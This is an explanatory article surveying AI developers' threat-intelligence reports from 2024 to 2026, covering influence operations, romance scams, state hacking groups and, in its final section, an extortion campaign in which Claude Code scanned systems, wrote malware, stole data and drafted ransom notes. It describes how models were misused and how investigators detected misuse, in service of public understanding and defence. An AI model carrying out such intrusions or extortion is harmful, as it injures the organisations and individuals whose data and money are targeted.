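# AI developers' threat-intelligence reports on malicious use, from chatbots to agents

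## What is a threat-intelligence report on AI misuse, and how is one made?

A threat-intelligence report on AI misuse is an AI developer's public account of misuse that it investigated and stopped on its own service. Security professionals use the term "threat actor" for a person or group that deliberately uses a system to do harm. The threat actors in these reports have included state hacking units, fraud rings, propaganda offices and at least one advertising agency. Most reports are collections of case studies, each describing who the actor appears to be, what they used the model for, how far the operation got and what the developer did about it.

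OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first such report in February 2024, and says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it was the first AI lab to do so. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It reported two more operations on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued reports in March, August and November 2025. On 10 September 2026 it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven areas of harm, from hacking to biological misuse, in more than 140 pages.

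Google and Microsoft differ somewhat from the other developers because they also run security businesses that track attackers on any platform. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes an "AI Threat Tracker" with the security firm Mandiant. The edition that the Hindustan Times covered in *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* discusses misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, but also attack software from many sources and hackers who tampered with a competitor's coding tool. Google handles misuse of Gemini as the other developers handle misuse of their models. It blocks the abuse, disables the accounts and feeds the findings into its safeguards, the Hong Kong newspaper am730 reported in *Google威脅情報報告*. Microsoft's threat-intelligence unit also writes about attackers in general. In July 2026 it described a method of stealing data from victims. Anthropic later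 noted that a Russian-speaking group it had caught using Claude relied on the same method.

Threat-intelligence reports are older than chatbots. Security firms had long reported on hacking groups, and by 2018 they were also reporting on influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The notes to Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) cite a fair sample of the work published before AI developers began writing their own reports: the security firm FireEye on a suspected Iranian network, Facebook on networks it had removed in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras, and Ben Nimmo's own investigations for the analytics company Graphika. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, later published a handbook for investigators in which members of Twitter's integrity team explained how they worked. OpenAI still draws on this earlier work; *PRC-linked influence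 operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) compares a campaign against OpenAI with Chinese campaigns, exposed by Mandiant and an Australian institute, against rare-earth companies.

### From a signal to a published case

One case from Anthropic's September 2026 report shows most of the process. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-54002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for an actor it has seen misusing AI. The actor ran a network of about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles and spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operators had Claude write some from scratch and rewrite others from real journalism, with a political slant to suit the country and whoever was paying.

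An investigation often starts when a classifier, an automated system that scores usage for signs of misuse, flags activity, or when the developer notices a pattern shared by several accounts. Anthropic found an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia through its internal detections. Other investigations start with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that follows the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a cluster of accounts that may have belonged to a Cambodian scam.

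In the GTG-54002 case, Anthropic found the account through investigations already under way. It gives an exact date for only one sign, which appeared on the open web, outside Claude. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Asking a chatbot to rewrite a news story is very ordinary, so investigators spend much of their effort connecting activities that look harmless individually. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In this case the connections were obvious. The roughly 70 sites appeared to be independent newsrooms and carried the bylines of journalists who did not exist, but the operators had registered them from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted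 them all behind a single deployment. Anthropic could therefore tie them to one account.

The next step is attribution, which means trying to identify who is responsible. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published 318 articles about the DRC, most of them favorable to its government, and Anthropic thought this might reflect paying customers with a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda. It could not confirm any customer, and it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

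Developers normally hedge in this way. OpenAI judged in June 2026 that one cluster of accounts probably belonged to staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its evidence included the language of the requests and a work report the operators had uploaded. OpenAI said only that a second cluster likely served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, and that it could not establish which institution the operators worked for. Readers mostly have to trust such judgments because the developer keeps the account records.

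After identifying the operation, Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, built new detection methods based on the network's behaviour, and published traces that other companies could use to find the remaining sites. Developers also share such findings privately, often well before they publish anything. After OpenAI banned accounts that wrote messages for a romance scam, it shared its findings with other companies. Meta then investigated and reported that the activity appeared to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia, something OpenAI would have struggled to learn from its own records.

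Publication is the last step, and for GTG-54002 it came one day less than a year after the three-minute burst of articles. Detection delay is the time from the first misuse to when the developer notices it, and disclosure delay is the time from stopping the misuse to publishing an account of it. Anthropic doesn't say when it banned the network, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact disclosure delay. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which puts the delay between about ten days and nine months. Anthropic also writes that it stopped the network early, before it could build a real audience. That may be true of the audience, but the network had already published 8,913 articles and was well past the planning stage.

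### What a developer can see

OpenAI describes AI companies as sitting between the upstream firms that supply email, hosting and internet access and the downstream websites and social networks where content ends up. From this position, the developer can read an actor's requests and the model's outputs, often while the operation is still being prepared. A social network usually encounters the operation only after its posts are circulating.

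A second advantage of the position is that actors use chatbots for their office work. Iranian propagandists in the September 2026 report used foreign phone numbers as cover but told Claude where they worked. The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the outlet this shortcut had helped get them caught.

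However, an actor's internal reports show what the actor wanted a superior or client to believe, which is not always true. CNA reported in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* that the same operators asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could falsely claim credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate all of their claims.

After the output leaves the service, the developer knows little more than any other researcher. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then relies on public posts, data from other companies and press reports. In a 2025 case, OpenAI saw an operator, probably in China, debug code for a tool to monitor protests abroad, but could not tell whether anyone had deployed it. The code mostly referred to a Meta model as the tool's engine. Actors often split their work among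 several companies' models, as OpenAI observed again in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each developer has only part of the record.

Another 2025 case shows how conclusions about an operation depend on what the observer can see. One actor used ChatGPT to write short English comments against a Chinese dissident, which fake accounts posted on X, and long Spanish articles against the United States, which Latin American news sites published. X could see the comments, and the news sites could see the articles and perhaps a payment. OpenAI could see that both came from the same ChatGPT accounts. It acknowledged that, from the comments alone, it might have attributed the whole operation to Spamouflage, a Chinese network that researchers had known about for years.

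The victim of a hack has an even narrower view, limited to signs such as unfamiliar log-ins, missing data and perhaps a ransom demand. It has the best evidence of the damage, but very little about the planning or the attacker's other victims at the time.

### The Breakout Scale

Developers cannot see how an influence operation affects its audience, so they use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for investigators who have no practical way to measure changes in opinion while an operation is running. He reasoned that a message must reach a community before it can persuade anyone there, and that an observer can track whether it does. The investigator looks for where the operators first planted the message, and then for "breakout moments", when people outside the operation carry it into a new community. The scale has six categories.

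| Category | Test | Example | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where the message began | A Chinese network on X that attacked US technology policy | OpenAI |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms without spread | GTG-54002 | Anthropic |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it | Nimmo |
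| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic |
| Five | Politicians or celebrities amplify it | The Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 | OpenAI, as CNA reported |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 theft and leak of US Democratic Party emails, which led to resignations | Nimmo |

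GTG-54002 meets the second of the two alternative criteria for Category Two. Its articles appeared on its own websites and X accounts, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else spread them. The rating does not depend on size, so a network with 70 websites and no readers gets the same rating as a single post that real users share on one platform.

In the Russian operation, the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. According to WXXI News, a Polish news outlet reported on one such event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. At the upper end of the scale, a politician's public comment places an operation in Category Five, and an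 actual ban would have met the test for Category Six.

Developers do not always apply the scale as Nimmo wrote it. Anthropic gave Category Three to an operation that produced fake news for rural Bangladesh because matching videos had appeared on several platforms. But it also wrote that it had found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them, so the operation seems to fit Category Two as Nimmo worded it.

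Nimmo himself warned that a message can spread without having an impact, as when a politician repeats it in a debate and it is rejected. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, is stricter. It counts only a change in behaviour, measured against what would have happened anyway, as influence. By that standard, none of the ratings in the table measures an effect. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects more narrowly that the scale suits operations seeking a mass audience but fits poorly where fake personas try to befriend people and settle into a community. Anthropic had raised the same point in 2025. The scale is still useful for comparing cases, as long as readers don't take a low category as proof of no effect.

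### Intrusions, indicators and agents

The reports describe a hacking attack as a series of phases, which security specialists call the kill chain. The Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 used AI in every phase. During reconnaissance, an attacker looks for targets and weak points. This group surveyed email and remote-access systems and listed people to deceive. Initial access is the first foothold, which the group gained mainly through phishing, tricking people into letting it into their accounts. The attacker then moves laterally, from one machine or account to others in the same organisation, and collects passwords along the way.

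The next phases are collection and exfiltration, which mean finding the valuable data and copying it out. GTG-20006 took hundreds of gigabytes. An attacker who wants to come back also sets up persistence, a way in that survives a password change or a clean-up. Criminals, unlike spies, usually finish by selling the data or demanding money for it. Anthropic tries to judge how much the AI contributed across these phases. It calls this contribution uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor could do with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth.

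An indicator of compromise is a technical trace of an intrusion, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that others can use to check whether the same attacker has hit them. While investigating accounts with a possible North Korean connection, OpenAI found previously unknown addresses from which malicious programs could be downloaded. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors' products now recognise the programs. People later disagreed about how many such traces a developer should publish.

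The last distinction is between chat misuse and agentic misuse. In chat misuse, someone asks a model for text, code or advice and then acts on the answer. A coding agent is a model connected to tools that let it write and run code and work through a task over many steps. In agentic misuse, the model itself carries out steps, such as running commands on a victim's network, with little human direction between them. GTG-54002 was highly automated but still closer to chat misuse, because Claude produced the articles and the operators' own system published them.

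Many cases fall between these two. Anthropic describes actors who used Claude as an engineering assistant, others who had it run commands while a person chose each target, and others whose agents worked against several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Even in these last cases, people generally still chose the targets and handled making money from the results. Some of them also used stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model and bills the key's owner, so activity on a stolen key appears under the name of a legitimate customer.

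When a model acts as an agent and runs commands itself, the commands pass through the developer's service and the results come back to it, so the developer's records can contain part of the attack itself as well as the drafting that preceded it. But the developer may have very little time to read them. The fake newsrooms of GTG-54002 took months to set up, whereas one breach of a software company in the same report took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

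## What did the reports on chatbot misuse find?

Between February 2024 and October 2025, developers mostly caught people using chatbots to write, translate and debug code. These people worked faster and often in more fluent English or Spanish, but few of them reached a large audience, and the developers repeatedly concluded that the models had given them no new abilities. The reports from that period are now dated because newer models have long since replaced the ones they describe. Chat misuse has continued, and in October 2026 OpenAI gave an influence operation the highest impact rating it had yet assigned.

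### The first disclosures, 2024

The series began on 14 February 2024 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and a companion account from Microsoft. The two companies had blocked five hacking groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft thwart "state-affiliated" attackers' malicious use of AI*, the groups had used OpenAI's models to research companies and security tools, translate technical articles, debug code and prepare phishing material. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking tasks. SecureWorld (2024) reported that Microsoft also thought the models added little to existing tools. A developer can judge how useful its models were from chat records without knowing what the hackers later did with the answers.

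OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered five operations that the company had stopped in the previous three months. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Their operators used the models to write comments and headlines, translate articles and do some debugging. Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the Israeli operation. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts connected to the firm, but only about 2,000 accounts had followed the Instagram ones, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. None of the five operations rated above Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

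Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told Dark Reading that text campaigns were largely ineffective because fewer and fewer people read that sort of content. He was more worried about images and video. Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI first reported in October 2024 and caught again in 2025, used ChatGPT to write scripts for short videos, some of which featured an AI-generated newsreader. The 50 videos on one of its YouTube channels drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers. Using video did not make this operation effective, though one case cannot settle whether video is a greater threat than text.

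### Regular reporting in 2025

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* in January 2025. The report surveyed how state-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini, and found that Iranian groups used it most. Google thought these actors were becoming more productive at ordinary tasks such as research, troubleshooting and translation, but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities.

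OpenAI's February 2025 update contained eight cases. Three were influence operations and two were scams. The others involved a surveillance tool, fraudulent job applicants and hackers with possible links to North Korea. One of the influence operations, which promoted a candidate in Ghana's presidential election, shows why investigators distrust engagement figures. Its Instagram account had about 900,000 followers, but more than half also followed the same account about Australian legislation. Many of its posts had 30 to 32 comments, and the operators had been using ChatGPT to write comments in batches of 30. OpenAI estimated that most posts had zero to two real comments.

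Anthropic's report of March 2025 described a service that ran political personas for paying clients through more than 100 social media accounts. Claude wrote text for the accounts and, unlike most chatbots in these reports, also decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. OpenAI later connected the service to an actor it had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z, so the actor had evidently continued to use AI after losing access to OpenAI's models.

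By June 2025 OpenAI had found ten new cases of misuse, four of them probably from China. Ben Nimmo, by then a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that the company was seeing a growing range of covert operations from China, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). One of these operations, which OpenAI called Sneer Review, wrote both sides of its online conversations. It posted a TikTok video with a false sexual allegation against Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment. The video showed 199 comments, fewer than the 220 that OpenAI had seen the network generate.

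The June cases also included people applying for remote technology jobs under false identities, in a pattern that researchers associate with North Korea. In February, such applicants had written their false employment histories by hand, with the model's help. By June, they were trying to automate writing their résumés. OpenAI could not say how many of them had been hired.

OpenAI's October 2025 update had seven case studies. Three were about hackers, two about influence operations, one about scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and one about users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One of these users asked for help writing a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghur-related people. The user asked only for the proposal, so OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built the system.

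### An influence operation in Latin American newspapers

Sponsored Discontent is OpenAI's name for the Chinese operation, described earlier, that used the same ChatGPT accounts to produce English comments and Spanish articles. It is a good example of what a chatbot did and did not contribute to these campaigns.

The comments attacked Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. The operators usually gave ChatGPT one of her posts or videos and asked it to respond. Accounts posing as Americans or Indians then posted the responses on X, where few people seem to have noticed them.

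The operators had ChatGPT translate and expand published Chinese-language articles. The resulting articles covered American homelessness, drug use, political violence and foreign policy, and criticised both main US parties. Output rose before the November 2024 summit of Pacific Rim economies in Peru. Newspapers and news sites often ran an article the day ChatGPT produced it. OpenAI listed 19 headlines from eight outlets in Peru, Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. Nearly all the outlets credited the same person, whom some linked to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication.

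The operators probably paid for at least some of this success. One site labelled an article as sponsored, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Nimmo said that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had previously found a Chinese influence operation translating long articles into Spanish and publishing them in Latin America, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). Paying a newspaper to print propaganda is an old method, but using ChatGPT saved the operators the cost and delay of hiring a translator.

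OpenAI put the operation in Category Four because the news sites were widely read, but it could not establish how many people had read the articles.

### A romance scam in Cambodia

The same February 2025 report described a type of scam often called pig butchering, in which a fake romantic partner gradually persuades the victim to "invest" money. OpenAI's account is unusually complete because the scammers, who mainly worked in Chinese, used ChatGPT to translate both sides of their conversations with victims.

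The scammers first replied publicly to social media posts by men who appeared to be over 40, using accounts with photographs of young women, at least some copied from real models or influencers. Many of the men worked in medicine, and many of the posts were about golf. Some posts were months or years old. If a man answered, the scammers moved to private messages and within days suggested a more secure messaging app. They used ChatGPT to translate the man's messages into Chinese and their own replies into Japanese or English. Sometimes ChatGPT wrote the reply itself in the voice of the fake woman. The scammers gave it her name, job and hobbies, and told it she was interested in online investment.

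The messages became more affectionate, and then the woman mentioned large profits from currencies, cryptocurrency or gold, which she usually credited to a relative in finance. She offered to show the target how it worked. After he put money into a trading app, the scammers reported large gains, and when he tried to withdraw them, they invented a fee.

The scam often failed. Some targets recognised it or told the "woman" to leave them alone. Other conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI thought the scammers had probably defrauded at least some people, but it could not see any payments. It therefore could not total the losses or compare them with what the gang would have taken using an ordinary translation program.

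A year later OpenAI reported a more automated version. Operation Date Bait, also very likely based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men with expensive tastes. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent targets to Telegram, where they received a mix of human and automated replies, and a "mentor" then pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. Managers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports estimating how much the scammers could extract from each victim in a final payment, which they called the "kill".

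The size of this operation is uncertain. OpenAI introduces it as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but is more careful in its section on impact. There it reports that the scammers' own inputs suggest they were in contact with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and the people contacted were not necessarily defrauded. The scammers' narrowly targeted advertisements also seem to have mattered a great deal in finding victims.

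### "Old playbooks"

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". This became the standard description of chatbot misuse. Google had reached much the same view in January, and the scam cases fit it well.

The sentence's claim about hacking rested on the three cases in that month's report. A Russian-speaking developer was working on software to steal passwords and control other people's computers. A group of Korean-language accounts worked on similar tools and on phishing emails. The third group wrote in Chinese and was interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and critics of the Chinese government. In each case OpenAI read the exchanges and found no evidence that the model had supplied anything the actors could not have found in public sources. The models refused openly malicious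 requests, and most of what the actors obtained was ordinary code that they could misuse elsewhere.

This is reasonable evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but much weaker evidence of what the hackers achieved. OpenAI could not see the Russian-speaking developer assemble or use the finished tools. Other researchers had connected the Korean-language activity to a malware campaign. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the campaign's malware, but thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while preparing their attacks. The Chinese-language group looked into automating its phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so.

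The standard of novelty also has a problem, because a technique can be public and still be beyond a particular person's skills. Anthropic's March 2025 report described someone with limited technical skill who used Claude to develop malware that would normally have required more expertise, although Anthropic could not confirm that the person had deployed it. OpenAI itself attributed the Chinese-language phishers' advantage to fluency, local knowledge and persistence. Fluency might reasonably count as a new ability for a hacker who previously could not write a convincing email in Japanese.

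Darren Linvill, an outside researcher, told NPR, the US public radio network, that AI had been more than a shortcut for an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. He said it gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thought they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems right about techniques, but it does not show that uplift was small, since uplift includes gains in speed and scale.

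Investigators have better evidence on influence operations, because they can find the finished posts online. The most useful test comes from Operation Fish Food, which OpenAI linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One operator asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed received 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The evidence that followers mattered is convincing, but ChatGPT wrote all six posts, so the comparison cannot show whether a human writer would have done better or worse.

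In another case from the February 2026 report, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. Later that month the same user returned with a status report on it and asked for help with the wording. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms. They had very little effect. The videos on YouTube had single-digit views, and the most popular meme on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108.

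The refusal did not prevent the campaign, which failed for other reasons. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. However, the user's reports described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that did use AI. It ran Chinese models on its own computers, where developers of closed models can observe very little of its work.

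OpenAI's sentence also covered only OpenAI's cases. Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed an extortion campaign that a coding agent largely carried out.

### Chat misuse in 2026

Chat misuse continued after agentic misuse began. OpenAI's February 2026 report had seven cases, including Date Bait and a second Cambodian scam, False Witness, which targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms and impersonated the FBI's internet crime unit. They promised to recover the victims' money, then demanded fees in advance. OpenAI again relied on the scammers' messages to estimate the losses, but public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms, which OpenAI noted, independently confirmed that the scam was real.

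The same report described No Bell, a probable Russian operation that placed articles on African news websites. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university library and Norway's national research archive and found no trace of him. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) described a fake institution, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts in Israel. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its members and published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration, by three researchers at a policy institute, appeared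 under the name of an Australian professor of food science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the Burke Institute also claimed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

ChatGPT was a small part of the operation. People in Russia used it to write social media posts advertising the Institute and replies to other people's posts on Substack. The website's articles and country reports came from elsewhere. Most of the promotional posts attracted few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The promotional posts also led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

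Dark Clark, the operation that reached Category Five, went further and hired real people. Its front was the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with a fictitious head, "Mia Clark". Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of NBC News reporting, OpenAI inferred that the Russians controlled the centre because the Russians' internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals.

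Besides the Peruvian school hoax described earlier, the operators circulated fake audio recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released in May 2026 during protests against the Bolivian government, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government issued a denial, 24 Chasa reported. AI-generated fakes were only a minority of the operators' work, however, and OpenAI again judged that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

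The Iranian operation that impressed Linvill appeared in the same October 2026 report under the name Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors, and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also wrote social media comments, but without success. Their internal reports used a misleading calculation to exaggerate the results, as Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* also noted.

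The table gives OpenAI's ratings for most of the influence operations discussed in this section, and for two others that help the comparison.

| Reported | Operation and likely origin | Main route to an audience | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations (China, Iran, Israel, Russia) | Social media and own websites | Two at most |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent (China), articles | Latin American news sites, at least partly paid | Four |
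| February 2025 | Empowering Ghana (commercial firm) | Own website and social media accounts | Two |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review (China) | TikTok and X | Low Three, if the engagement was real |
| June 2025 | High Five (Philippines) | Comments on TikTok and Facebook | Two |
| October 2025 | Stop News (Russia) | Own websites and video channels | Two, reduced from Three |
| February 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | African news websites | Low Four |
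| February 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | X and Telegram accounts, some very large | High Three |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | Posts on X | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Fake institute, social media, Telegram | Low Three |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | Articles pitched to online outlets | Four |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Social media | Two |
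| October 2026 | Dark Clark (Russia) | Fake think tank, hoaxes and forgeries | Five |

Every operation rated Four or above got its material into news outlets, but this is partly because Category Four requires it. The two rows for Bogus Bylines are more informative, because the same people used the same chatbot for both activities and the articles spread much further than the comments. According to NPR, OpenAI also found in its October cases that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

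An operation can receive even a Category Four rating without fooling an editor. Sponsored Discontent seems to have paid for at least one article. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior staff review, as NPR noted. Ratings can also change with better evidence. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. French government investigators and other researchers then showed that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had inserted their material without the sites' knowledge.

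The highest-rated operation relied heavily on local employees and old-fashioned hoaxes, and the company published only selected cases, which cannot show a representative trend. The rise in ratings from Two to Five is therefore not proof that AI was making propaganda more persuasive.

### How investigators learned to work

Over two and a half years of such cases, developers learned to start their investigations with content. Their models refused plainly malicious requests, and investigators checked the remaining text for signs of a scam, a false persona or a propaganda theme, then searched for the same text online. Actors noticed this and began to disguise their output. Scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many internet users had come to see as a sign of AI writing. An Iranian operator seems to have reworded articles before publishing them, and OpenAI used its own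 models to determine that the two versions probably had the same source.

Investigators also grouped accounts that wrote in the same language, were active during the same office hours, used the same personas or supplied content to the same websites. In Operation Trolling Stone, which defended a Russian man arrested in Argentina and accused of leading a cult, some ChatGPT accounts produced articles and others produced comments on those articles. The users appeared to be in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere. OpenAI could see them exchanging instructions, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account.

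Groups often kept operating after a developer banned them from its chatbot. OpenAI acted against the Ghanaian network in November 2024, but the network kept publishing on its website and social media accounts until the day after the December election. The Philippine marketing company behind High Five apparently tried several times to get back into ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that after it banned a Chinese network that posted about the South China Sea, a Philippine news site found some of the network's accounts still active on X.

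OpenAI wrote up some of its cases in collections published in February, June and October 2025 and February 2026, each with seven to ten case studies. It then turned to shorter posts about one or two operations. A four-month gap between reports was tolerable when people still had to post the comments, send the emails or run the code themselves, and the same operators were likely to return with much the same methods.

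## What happened in the two agent-run campaigns disclosed in 2025?

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and extort money from them. Claude Code is a version of Claude that works in a programmer's command line, where it can run commands as well as write them. On 13 November Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude Code had worked with even less direction.

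### The extortion campaign, GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the main account of the extortionist, whom the company labelled GTG-2002. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaign appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. Anthropic did not name a country. The person apparently wanted Claude to reply in Russian, but that is weak evidence of nationality.

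Most accounts of the case repeat the number 17, though many are less careful than Anthropic in describing it. Anthropic described an operation "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations in just the last month", and in a post summarising the report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the actor had "targeted" at least 17. Neither phrase means that 17 break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic gave no separate count of successful ones. The organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude also took data from a defence contractor and a financial institution.

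The length of the campaign is also unclear. Anthropic counted 17 victims in "the last month," but Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months. Anthropic later said it discovered the case in June 2025, so "the last month" probably doesn't mean the month before publication. The company may have written the passage soon after finding the operation and counted the victims from only part of it.

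Anthropic divides the campaign into five phases. First, Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator mostly attacked whoever turned out to be vulnerable. During the break-ins, Claude identified the most important machines on a network, extracted passwords and helped the operator gain wider access. It also wrote malware, and produced new versions when the early ones were detected.

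In the fourth phase, Claude copied data that included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to US arms-export rules. It went through thousands of individual records from several organisations and sorted them by how the operator might make money from them.

The last phase was extortion. The operator threatened to publish the victim's files rather than encrypting them and charging for the key, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude analysed the victim's stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote what Anthropic calls a "profit plan", which compared blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, and extorting the individuals who appeared in it.

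Anthropic published a simulated plan that its staff wrote after studying the real files. The imaginary victim is an organisation that depends on donors. The plan lists the organisation's budget, cash and salaries, estimates the black-market price of its donor records, and gives a probability that direct blackmail will work. It recommends approaching the organisation first and keeping the other options in reserve.

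Claude then wrote each victim a ransom note that included exact financial figures, staff numbers, and threats based on regulations in the victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased over time, and appeared when the victim's computers started up.

Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in its section on the ransom notes, but describes them as "occasionally exceeding $500,000" in its summary of the case. Probably most fell within the range and a few were higher.

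Nobody outside the operation seems to know whether any victims paid. Gizmodo called the campaign the most profitable AI-assisted crime known, but acknowledged in the same article that the amount extorted was unclear. Anthropic wrote that Claude had calculated "optimal" ransom amounts, but that claim is also hard to accept without any record of payments. The demands show that Claude could use financial accounts to come up with a plausible ransom, but they are little evidence that the amount was right.

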